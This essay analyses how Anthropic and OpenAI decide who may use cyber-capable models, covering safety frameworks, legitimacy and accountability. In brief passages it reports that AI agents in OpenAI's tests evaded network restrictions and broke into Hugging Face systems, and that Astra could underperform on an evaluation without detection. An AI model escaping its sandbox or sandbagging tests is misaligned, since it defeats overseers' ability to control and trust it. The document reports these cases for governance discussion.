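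Some computer systems have the same problem. Hospitals and utilities often run old equipment that its maker no longer patches, and replacing it can take longer than the lead that closed models had in 2026. Early access to a model that finds flaws is much less useful to these organisations than money to disconnect or replace the flawed machines.

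## Who inside a company weighs the benefits against the harms?

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, employees test a new model and the chief executive decides whether its risks are acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither company's policy requires the board to vote before an ordinary release. Tests can measure how well a model breaks into software, but these executives have to use their own judgement to decide whether a few months' head start for defenders is worth keeping the model from a hospital that wants it now.

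### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's publicly available models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report, other employees look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether Anthropic's plans can go ahead. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

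The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, receive the report and the internal criticism after the decision. They have to approve the report only if "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, plays a major role in the decision. The policy doesn't specify who determines whether it did. The board could presumably still overrule the chief executive under its ordinary powers, but the policy doesn't require it to consider each release.

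The policy's capability thresholds cover four things: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, models that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and models that could automate the work of top research teams. None concerns finding or exploiting software flaws, which is a large gap for a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic's change log does not list a cybersecurity threshold that the company dropped after April.

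It seems no threshold obliged Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. On 2 April, five days before announcing the model, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The restriction looks like a use of that freedom. It may well have been a good decision, but outsiders have no written standard to judge it by and cannot use the policy to predict what Anthropic will do with the next such model.

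Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their criticism will usually arrive after the decision. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

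### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does have thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes a bottleneck that limits attackers, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help
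- invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a user gives it only a general goal

OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. It runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals could hide what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deeper study by human experts or outside testers. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the terms of release.

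At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The company's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members, for a year at a time, and can act without waiting for their advice. A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

The framework gives benefits a smaller role than Anthropic's policy does. When the Safety Advisory Group judges a set of safeguards, it considers what the model can do, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and what other developers have already released. These factors do not include how the model would help defenders. If anyone formally weighs that benefit, it is the chief executive, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

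It is also somewhat unclear who does the preparatory work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 follows a similar pattern. It sets "critical capability levels", including for cyberattacks. If a model reaches one, an internal governance body must accept the company's safety case before the model's general release. Google names several councils that might be involved but no individual with the final say, so outsiders know less about who decides there than at Anthropic or OpenAI.

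### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public example of such a decision. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

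OpenAI was already dealing with a serious incident in which AI agents in its internal tests had got around network restrictions between May and July and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and new monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI gave up training time and computing power for these measures, which is some evidence that it took the risk seriously.

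OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In one assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

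Deciding what counts as "sufficiently" takes judgement, as one of the published figures illustrates. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made five such requests, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, there would be a 36 percent chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.915⁵). OpenAI's filters and monitoring should stop some of those attempts, so the real figure is probably lower, but someone still had to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

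The framework also has a seemingly much stricter rule, which requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI specified none in the 2025 text, where it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI released Astra while still citing the old thresholds. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as unfinished.

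OpenAI announced detailed safeguards in August and stopped work that did not comply with them, which counts in its favor. But the timing means it was writing the standard for Astra in the same weeks it was deciding whether Astra met it.

Breaking the older rule would probably not have broken California's SB 53 either. That law requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but OpenAI has designated a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for that purpose. Under that document, OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and accepts the remaining risk if it considers that risk acceptable after allowing for safety margins. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents, so both companies' best-known safety policies are largely promises that the state may not be able to enforce.

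### What the companies publish

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Must publish under its own policy | Risk Reports, with reasons for accepting the risks and a notice of each redaction | For major releases, the scope and results of tests, the reasons for release, and information on safeguards for models above the High threshold |
| Shares only inside the company | The full report, with at least 200 employees; internal criticism, with the board and the Trust | A summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, for employees who ask |
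| Need not publish | Whether the two decision-makers disagreed, or what critics persuaded them to change | What the group recommended, or whether the chief executive followed its advice |

These documents sometimes disclose findings that a company would leave out if it only wanted to advertise its model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without being caught.

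The missing information is mostly about disagreement. If the Safety Advisory Group had recommended another month of tests for Astra and the chief executive had refused, OpenAI could have published every test result and its reasons for release without mentioning the advice. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that the most informative number about control is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Neither company's policy requires it to publish that number.

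### What outside testers contribute

Government testers, mainly CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, can check some of the companies' factual claims. They do not profit from a model's sales, and they can run the same test on competing companies' models. The British institute could therefore compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on its simulated 32-step attack, even though neither developer had any reason to give its rival an unreleased model. Government testers may also know more than a company does about how real attackers work.

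OpenAI promised in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, but under its framework outside tests take place only if OpenAI thinks a model needs them and they are "available and feasible". The results go to the Safety Advisory Group along with the other evidence. They are advisory, so the chief executive could still release the model even if testers found a serious weakness.

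Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They point out that in football a referee, not the players, calls the fouls. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. This would let evaluators see much more, but would not in itself give them a veto.

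If every tester had a veto, the most pessimistic one could block useful models. Testers who only advise can still influence a company. If a government institute warned that a model's safeguards were weak and the company released it anyway, the company could hardly claim after an attack that nobody had known. The warning puts much more pressure on the company if the institute publishes it or passes it to a regulator than if only the company sees it.

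### Questions that tests cannot answer

Tests are useful for questions of fact, such as how much the model helps an attacker, how often the safeguards fail, and how likely a particular user is to leak access. The answers may be very uncertain, but more evidence would improve them. No amount of evidence would settle whose security should count, how long defenders should have to wait, or how much extra weight to give a rare disaster.

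Choices of this second sort are easy to overlook when they take the form of a technical threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which follows the law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 hospital patients would therefore meet the second threshold but not the first. OpenAI says it has other safeguards for smaller harms, and reserving the most demanding process for the largest may be sensible. But no experiment could determine whether the threshold should be 50 deaths or 2,000.

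Now take a decision about a single user. A foreign water utility applies for access to a model that finds software flaws. Access would bring 10 units of protection to the people who drink its water. There is a 0.5 percent chance that the utility would leak the access, and a leak would do 1,000 units of harm in the company's own country. The expected harm is 0.5 percent of 1,000, or 5 units. The company should admit the utility if:

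*weight given to foreigners × protection > probability of a leak × harm*

| What the company assumes | Protection | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people count equally | 10 | 5 | Admit |
| Benefits to foreigners count at 0.4 | 4 | 5 | Refuse |
| All people count equally, but a disaster counts as three times its size | 10 | 15 | Refuse |
| All people count equally, but the chance of a leak is 1.2 percent | 10 | 12 | Refuse |

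The facts are the same in the first three rows. Two executives could agree on every test result and still disagree about the utility, because one cares less about foreigners or more about disasters. With these numbers, the decision changes when the weight given to foreigners falls below 0.5. Only the last row involves a disagreement about facts, which an inspection of the utility's security might resolve.

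Where the harm would fall also matters. If half of it would fall on foreigners, an executive who counts them at 0.4 should discount that half too. The harm from a leak would then be 500 + 0.4 × 500 = 700 units, and the expected harm 3.5 units. That is less than the 4 units of protection, so even this executive should admit the utility. A company that discounts benefits abroad but counts harm abroad in full is inconsistent, and will refuse too many foreign applicants by its own standard.

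Delay raises a similar problem. Suppose that three months of extra checks would halve the chance of a leak, but that the utility would lose a quarter of its protection while it waited. By waiting, the company would expect 7.5 units of protection and 2.5 units of harm, a net gain of 5. Admitting the utility immediately also gives a net gain of 5. Because the net gains are equal, the decision depends on whether the company worries more about a small chance of disaster or about leaving a water supply exposed for another three months.

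Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish how much weight they give to different benefits and harms. Exact numbers would suggest a precision that nobody has, but a company could at least state whether it gives priority to its own country, or how much protection it would give up to avoid a rare disaster. Without that, a utility that is denied access cannot tell whether the company doubted the utility's security or cared less about its customers.

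### Choosing users by hand or by published criteria

At first, Anthropic chose which organisations to give access based on their importance to everyone else, while OpenAI objected to choosing centrally and preferred criteria that anyone could try to meet.

A company has the strongest case for choosing who gets access when places are scarce and time is short. In June, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough for general release of a model like Mythos Preview. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If each new user adds a similar risk of a leak, it makes sense to start with a software supplier whose fixes protect 100 million people rather than whoever applies first.

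Anthropic has to know which organisations are important, and it will know its own business partners and large American companies better than a water utility abroad. It also measures importance by the number of people an attack could affect, which puts small countries at a disadvantage. A utility that serves all 6 million people in a small country may be the most important organisation there is for them, but it would fall far short of the 100 million that Anthropic estimated for most of its new partners. Anthropic could make an exception, but the utility would depend on Anthropic to consider one.

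OpenAI's approach avoids this problem because an organisation the company has never heard of can apply. It is also easier to expand, since software can check a passport in seconds but cannot judge how much a utility matters to its region. But the objection to central decisions goes too far, because someone at OpenAI still chooses which evidence counts, and that choice affects who gets access.

Suppose that 1,000 honest defenders and 10 criminals apply, and that OpenAI is choosing between two equally objective checks:

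| Check | Honest defenders admitted | Criminals admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid passport | 950 | 8 |
| Valid passport and professional security certificate | 300 | 1 |

Requiring the certificate keeps out 7 more criminals and 650 more defenders, or about 93 defenders for each criminal. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a criminal could do, how much the defenders need the model, and how the company weighs the two. The decision to require the certificate is therefore a subjective judgment, even if the check is objective.

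Both checks measure what people can supply as well as whether they are honest. A volunteer who maintains important software may have no passport or no money for a certificate, while a criminal with a clean record and a good income may have both. OpenAI's actual requirements for individuals, such as a paid plan and a physical security key, are cheap for an American professional but may be an obstacle for a student in a poorer country.

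Published criteria still have a large advantage over a list. The company makes the difficult choice once, in a rule that people can read and criticise, and applicants can find out what they lack. Critics could point out that requiring a certificate excludes 650 defenders and propose another form of proof, but they could not challenge a private decision to leave a utility off a list in the same way.

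OpenAI has relied on more than criteria for its riskiest models. It did not explain in its Astra announcement how it chose the first testers for advanced cybersecurity work.

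## By what right do companies make these decisions?

A company may normally refuse to sell what it owns, and in April 2026 Anthropic could also cite an emergency that no public body was ready to handle. These reasons justify a short restriction much better than a lasting power to choose who gets protection first. The people whose banks, hospitals and water supplies depended on that choice had no say in it, and by the autumn the emergency had largely passed.

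### Power, good results and the right to decide

*Legitimacy* is the right to make rules for others. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview because it controlled the only copies, but that control did not by itself give it the right to decide. Good results would not give it that right either. If a stranger breaks into a house and repairs its dangerous wiring, the owner is safer, but the stranger still had no right to enter.

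*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. In this account, to rule is to issue rules and penalize people for breaking them or reward people for following them. If an institution has this right, people have a reason to respect its rules even when they dislike a particular one, much as someone who joins a club has a reason to follow rules that seem pointless.

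A software company does not obviously rule anyone by picking its customers. A bank that Anthropic turned away in April had broken no rule and faced no penalty. But Anthropic's deadlines for publishing flaws fit the definition well. A volunteer who maintains a free program may never have agreed to anything with Anthropic, but still faces consequences for missing the company's new 30-day deadline for a serious flaw. The access rules are a milder case because they offer a large benefit, early protection, to those who meet Anthropic's conditions.

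### Consent, procedure and results

Suppose a foreign water utility applies for access to a Mythos model and Anthropic refuses. Whether Anthropic had the right to refuse depends on where legitimacy comes from.

If the right to decide comes from *consent*, the people who drink the water, or someone who represents them, must have agreed to let Anthropic decide, and they did not. The utility accepted Anthropic's terms when it applied, but that agreement may count for little. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak country's decision to join the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary, because the country would lose so much by staying out. A security firm whose competitors all use Mythos is in a similar position when it accepts a clause that lets Anthropic end its access.

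If legitimacy comes from *fair procedure*, Anthropic must publish its criteria, explain its decision and let the utility respond. An applicant that loses under such a procedure can still accept the result. But a fair procedure doesn't make the criteria themselves fair. Anthropic's preference for suppliers with huge numbers of users would count against a small country's utility, however carefully Anthropic applied it.

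If this right comes from *good results*, it depends on whether Anthropic's choices protect people better than someone else's would. In a version of this view that Volokh (2026) traces to Locke, public and private bodies are interchangeable and the more capable one should do the job. Anthropic would then have a strong claim, because it knows its model better than any ministry does. But philosophers such as Chiara Cordelli argue that some decisions lose their authority when private parties make them, even if they make them well. Judging Anthropic by its results is also difficult in practice, because it holds most of the evidence about them.

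### A standard for institutions that nobody elected

Buchanan and Keohane combined these sources. They wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which make rules for billions of people who cannot vote them out. They thought demanding worldwide democracy was unrealistic, because there is no global electorate with shared institutions and public debate. They also thought the agreement of governments was not enough, because a government that abuses its own citizens has no legitimacy to give these bodies.

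Their standard has several parts, which can be applied to Anthropic's control of Mythos models:

| Requirement | Meaning | Anthropic's access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Democracies that respect rights continue to agree to the arrangement | Missing in April; the US government now helps review the top tier, but other democracies have no stated role |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights | Probably met |
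| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would do much better | Plausible in April; weaker since an open-weight model caught up |
| Integrity | Conduct matches the institution's stated goals and procedures | Mixed: many fixes to widely used software, but few early partners in water, power or health |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can get information and argue for different terms | Poor in April; better since Anthropic published criteria in October |

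Moral acceptability, benefit and integrity each strengthen an institution's claim, and the more fully it satisfies them, the stronger the claim. Openness has a special role because outsiders often cannot check the other three directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to someone who won't let a mechanic inspect the used car they are selling, so that a buyer can reasonably assume the worst.

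Anthropic had a better excuse than the car seller for keeping most of its first members' names secret, because attackers could have used a published list to choose whose accounts to steal. But it could have published its membership criteria without naming anyone.

This standard does not fit companies neatly, because it was designed for institutions that governments created. Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public, which is closer to the situation in April. Bernstein (2011) argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that the requirements depend partly on which communities have to accept an institution's authority. On that view, a standard that satisfies Anthropic's corporate partners might not satisfy a European government.

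### How private regulators win and lose acceptance

In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, Black (2008) asks the sociological question of why people accept rules from private bodies without legal authority. She finds three kinds of reason. Acceptance is *pragmatic* if the body serves people's interests, *moral* if they approve of its aims or methods, and *cognitive* if they take it for granted and can hardly imagine an alternative. Different groups can accept the same body for different reasons. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, certifies timber from well-managed forests. Suppliers may accept its rules because certified wood sells, and shoppers because they care about forests.

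Pragmatic acceptance is the least durable of the three. Anthropic's partners had an obvious interest in Project Glasswing, but a partner that can get an equally good model elsewhere has much less reason to accept Anthropic's conditions. Deadlines for disclosing flaws have a firmer basis, because security researchers have used them for years and many now take them for granted.

A private regulator can win acceptance by doing what its critics ask, by choosing which critics to satisfy, or by associating itself with organisations that people already trust. Anthropic probably benefited from this kind of association when it listed the Linux Foundation and some of the world's largest companies as launch partners. But allies may want something in return. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, had to give up its blacklists of countries to get the World Bank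 and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce its standards. By bringing the US government into its top tier, Anthropic could gain acceptance among US officials but lose it among EU officials.

An organization can undermine its legitimacy by trying to please everyone. The internet naming body ICANN repeatedly changed its membership and procedures in response to different critics, and Black cites research concluding that it ended up with little legitimacy with anyone.

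She also suggests that a regulator will ignore a group's demands when it does not depend on the group, the group cannot pressure it, and the demands have little support from others, fit poorly with the regulator's aims, would limit its freedom, and offer uncertain benefits. A rural hospital that wants a say in Anthropic's criteria is in a weak position on most of these counts. The US government can also limit Anthropic's freedom, but Anthropic depends on the government and cannot ignore its pressure.

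Anthropic needs acceptance less than most of the bodies Black studied. The Forest Stewardship Council has to persuade each timber company to join, but Anthropic can cut off a customer's access. It can therefore enforce its rules even if it is unpopular, at least until customers can get the same abilities elsewhere.

### The case against the companies

Nobody outside Anthropic authorised it to choose. Just Security wrote that Anthropic's restraint left the public relieved but not protected. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, gives the British East India Company and privateers as earlier examples of private organisations with great power over security. Unlike Anthropic, both had government authorisation. The East India Company had a royal charter, and privateers carried letters of marque, which gave them written permission to attack enemy ships. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos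 is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* stressed how unusual it was for a private company to decide alone who was on the access list.

A second objection is that the people affected have no say in these decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls it *domination* when someone has the power to interfere in other people's lives and those people cannot control that power. Such power is objectionable even if its holder is kind. A security firm whose access Anthropic can withdraw has a reason not to criticise Anthropic in public, just as a tenant whose landlord can evict them at any time has a reason to stay on good terms.

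Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses both objections in comparing six ways of governing AI. He rates each on the same six questions as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The question about legitimacy is whether an arrangement's decisions are publicly justified in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. He rates AI companies' voluntary commitments as failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience.

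His evidence was that the companies write the commitments, define the risks and choose the tests. They negotiated their 2023 promises to the White House without public debate or a vote in Congress, and the companies that made further promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul did so voluntarily. None of the six arrangements was rated "strong" on legitimacy. American regulation of medical AI and international nuclear inspections were rated "adequate". The EU AI Act was rated only "strained", although an elected parliament had passed it, partly because unelected standards bodies turn its principles into technical rules.

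The rating for companies depends heavily on how Rost defines failure. His question is about public reasons, but he describes a failing arrangement as one in which private actors exercise something like government authority without democratic approval or accountability to the people affected. A company could publish excellent reasons for every decision and still fail. The result is therefore a clear statement of the objection that nobody authorised the companies, but it adds little independent evidence for it. Rost was also the only rater, and he assessed commitments from 2023 to 2025, before Project Glasswing existed.

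### Why "credible defender" is a political judgement

People would disagree about who counts as a credible defender of the common good, so Anthropic might not avoid politics by giving such defenders its best models first. An American company might think of the firms that run the cloud services its customers use, while the citizens of a smaller country might think of their own government's cybersecurity agency.

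Deciding which governments get access is harder if two rivals claim the same country. Giving either one access would help it secure its networks against the other, while refusing both would favour whichever was already stronger. Anthropic would also need a policy for elected governments that start to jail their opponents. Cutting off such a government's cybersecurity agency might weaken the government, but would also leave the country's hospitals exposed. And if a small democracy received access, a powerful neighbour might threaten it into sharing what it had.

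Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to human rights abuses. The principles might give Anthropic a reason to refuse a repressive government, but not the authority to decide which of two rival governments is legitimate.

Most of Anthropic's early choices were much less political. Few people would object to Cisco checking its own routers for flaws. The choices get harder as access spreads from software makers to governments and the organisations that depend on them. Anthropic's October criteria already involve political judgements, for instance about applicants that serve the military or police. A democratic government might not make these decisions any better than Anthropic, but voters could remove it.

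### Did vetted access protect the already protected?

The best-known criticism of who was left out of Project Glasswing came from David Mussington, who led infrastructure security at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, from 2021 to 2024. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, he wrote that "Project Glasswing protects the protected". The launch partners already had some of the world's best security teams. Small water utilities, rural electricity co-operatives, regional hospitals and mid-sized manufacturers lacked such teams, though some of them run pumps, valves and turbines that attackers might want to disrupt.

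Mussington also thought the restriction hindered attackers less than it seemed to. In one experiment, researchers searched Google's Chrome browser for vulnerabilities using software that coordinated several AI agents, all running on a mid-range open-weight model. They found ten zero-days, two of them critical. If attackers can do this without Mythos, withholding Mythos from a hospital does less to stop them, and the hospital still goes without its help.

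The criticism is more convincing about who received direct help than about who became safer. A hospital that installs its suppliers' fixes benefits without using the model, though those fixes don't help with badly configured networks or unpatched old equipment. Many small organisations have nobody who could operate a model like Mythos, as Mussington acknowledged, so access would be of little use to, for example, a rural water company with no security staff.

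He therefore proposed sending help through the federal agencies that are legally responsible for each kind of critical infrastructure. An agency could scan equipment that many small utilities share and help them with repairs. He thought there was still some time to do this, because the best models completed an average of only 1.3 of the 7 steps in realistic attacks on industrial control systems.

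**Open-source maintainers** could apply for access from the first day, and Anthropic gave money to organisations that support them. Their main complaint was the work Anthropic sent them. A volunteer could decline to use Mythos Preview but could not stop Anthropic from using it on their code and reporting thousands of possible flaws. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down had some influence, but only because Anthropic chose to listen.

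**Allied states** had to negotiate for access. Mussington noted that all 12 launch partners were American and that no allied country's cyber emergency team was among them. Britain's AI Security Institute had access, but the EU agency ENISA did not. According to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, the European Commission negotiated with Anthropic for weeks, and no EU law could compel the company to agree.

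Anthropic's later expansions of access addressed part of the criticism. The June round added organisations in power, water and healthcare, and reportedly ENISA, which later lost its access. But Anthropic still favoured large suppliers, so the smallest utilities remained outside. The August code scanner helped organisations that have their own code more than those that only buy software. Only the October tiers let a small hospital apply directly to use the model for defensive work, if it had the skills to do so.

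Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must solve a problem because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Anthropic does not owe rural hospitals help merely because it can provide it. But it announced Project Glasswing as an effort to secure the world's most critical software, and an institution weakens its claim to legitimacy if it promises broad benefits and then leaves out the weakest. Critics can fairly hold Anthropic to that promise, but the wider duty to protect hospitals belongs mainly to governments.

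### How far do the companies' defences reach?

A company that owns a model can normally choose its customers, and no law required Anthropic to sell Mythos Preview to anyone. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic had to release the model. But ownership would also have entitled Anthropic to sell it to everyone, including careless or malicious buyers, so anyone who defends the April decision only on this ground has no basis for objecting if another company releases a model recklessly.

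The freedom to refuse customers is also weaker when they have nowhere else to go. English common law required innkeepers to take in travellers who could pay, partly because those turned away at night might find no other bed. For a short time in April, an organisation that Anthropic refused could not get an equivalent model. OpenAI's vetted programme and its release of GPT-5.5 soon made a refusal less serious. Competition therefore strengthens the argument from ownership, but makes it harder for any one company to keep dangerous abilities scarce.

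The lead over open-weight models lasted about seven months. If Anthropic had held a three-month public consultation before giving anyone access, it would have used up about 43 percent of that time. That was a strong reason to start immediately with a few software makers, but it does not explain why Anthropic kept its selection criteria private, since it could have published them while its first partners were working. OpenAI had been taking applications since February.

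*The Mythos Paradox*, by the newsletter writer benvanroo, argues that the decision should not have been Anthropic's, but that the company took the most responsible option available because there was no established way to hand such a decision to the government. Anthropic also had some reason to doubt that the government would decide fairly. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk and that a federal court had found this to be illegal retaliation.

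A public body can help with a decision without having the final say. American infrastructure agencies could have recommended small utilities, and allied governments could have named the suppliers they most depended on. Anthropic is justified in making the decision itself because no regulator has the power to make it, but that doesn't justify having consulted so narrowly.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution can be legitimate even if it falls short on moral acceptability, benefit or integrity. The exception applies only if there is no feasible alternative, the situation without the institution would be bad enough, and there is reason to think the institution can and will correct its faults. They do not extend this exception to institutions that lack consent, but the same test is useful there.

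In April, an emergency could plausibly justify Anthropic's control of its spring models. No authority had the power to decide, a general release might have helped many attackers, and Anthropic had said that an independent body might take over some of the work. By December, the European Commission could order tests and press for restrictions, the US government was intervening in access decisions, and anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 in the British tests. Anthropic had published criteria but still made most of the decisions itself. The emergency had therefore ended, even if some restrictions on the spring models remained sensible.

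Anthropic and OpenAI now expect much stronger models and release new ones every few months, so they have time to agree on a procedure before one that could create another emergency arrives. Each time they argue that nobody was ready, the argument is less convincing.

### Would an independent body have a better claim?

In April, Anthropic suggested an independent body for "continued work on these large-scale cybersecurity projects". That work covers finding and fixing flaws, but Anthropic did not say that the body would decide who gets a model or that Anthropic would obey it. Such a body could improve cooperation without changing who has the right to make these decisions.

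The newsletter essay *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* (2026) proposes something much stronger, a new body with its own board and funding, because OpenAI would probably not submit to a group led by Anthropic. The essay is by someone who helped design the Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta's decisions about what people post. It sets out four conditions for credible self-governance: expert assessment independent of the companies, real consequences for staying out, participation across the industry, and support from regulators, insurers or courts. Cloud providers could refuse to offer models from companies that did not join. If a member broke a public promise to follow the rules, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the promise as deceptive under existing law.

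The essay warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel whose established members deny licences to newcomers. The essay's own proposal for cloud providers carries that risk, because Google, one of those providers, would help enforce rules against Anthropic and OpenAI while selling models that compete with theirs. To limit the risk, the essay suggests standard tests that developers know in advance and quick, predictable decisions.

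Making a board independent of Anthropic would still not give the people affected a say. A board of AI companies, cloud providers and security experts could be fair and competent without including anyone from a rural hospital or a small country. One model is the Forest Stewardship Council, which divides its members into social, environmental and economic chambers and balances their votes. An AI body could do the same with developers, professional defenders, and the organisations and governments that would suffer from an attack.

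This would slow decisions down, and every additional person who learned of an unfixed flaw could leak it. Black describes a similar conflict in other private regulators, where the companies that must follow the rules want experts in charge and the wider public wants representatives. The representatives could reduce this conflict by debating and setting the access criteria in public before a new model arrives. A small expert staff could then apply the criteria quickly and keep the details of individual flaws secret.

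Anthropic has not handed over control in this way and still writes its own access criteria.

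## To whom do companies answer for their decisions?

For most decisions about access, nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can make the company both explain and reverse its decision. An applicant who is wrongly refused can apply again, but only to the same company. The victim of a leak can sue but is unlikely to win. The public can read what the companies publish. Since September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has also been asking both companies questions.

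### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, set out the usual test in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). People are accountable to a *forum*, such as a court or a parliament, if they must explain and justify what they did, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences.

A company that publishes a long safety report is like a restaurant that posts a description of its kitchen hygiene in the window, unless someone can question the report and act on the answers. Customers learn something from the notice, but they can't check it. An inspector meets all three conditions if they can open the fridge, ask why the meat is warm and close the restaurant.

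Rost applied the same three conditions when he compared ways to govern AI. He found that all three were met for medical AI in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration reviews devices before sale, expert committees and Congress can ask questions, and the agency can order a recall. None were met for AI companies' voluntary commitments. He wrote in April 2026, before the European Commission could enforce its rules and before the FTC began investigating, so his finding about the companies is now too strong for their conduct as a whole, but it is still nearly true of their decisions about individual users.

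| Who wants an answer | Does the company have to explain? | Who can question and judge it? | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrongly refused applicant | It sends a decision but does not promise reasons | The company's own reviewers | A different decision next time |
| Someone harmed through leaked access | Yes, if a lawsuit gets far enough | A court | Damages, if the victim proves the company responsible |
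| The public | In part, under disclosure laws | Regulators, legislators and the press | Fines, corrective orders in the EU, lost trust |

### Refusal and removal

Anthropic emails each applicant to its Cyber Verification Program a decision or a request for more information. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if something has changed or the evidence is stronger. Applicants can download a copy of what they submitted but cannot correct or withdraw it while Anthropic is considering it.

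Reapplying works well for clerical mistakes. Suppose a testing firm has changed its name but its accreditation still carries the old one. Anthropic asks for evidence in the applicant's current name, so it rejects the application. The firm gets a new certificate, applies again and is admitted. But suppose Anthropic rejected the firm because it overestimated how much of the firm's work is for the police. The firm may never learn why, and it has no better document to send.

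If reviewers refuse one honest applicant in ten through random error, a second attempt reduces the share refused to one in a hundred. Reapplying doesn't help when the criterion itself is mistaken, because every application will fail for the same reason.

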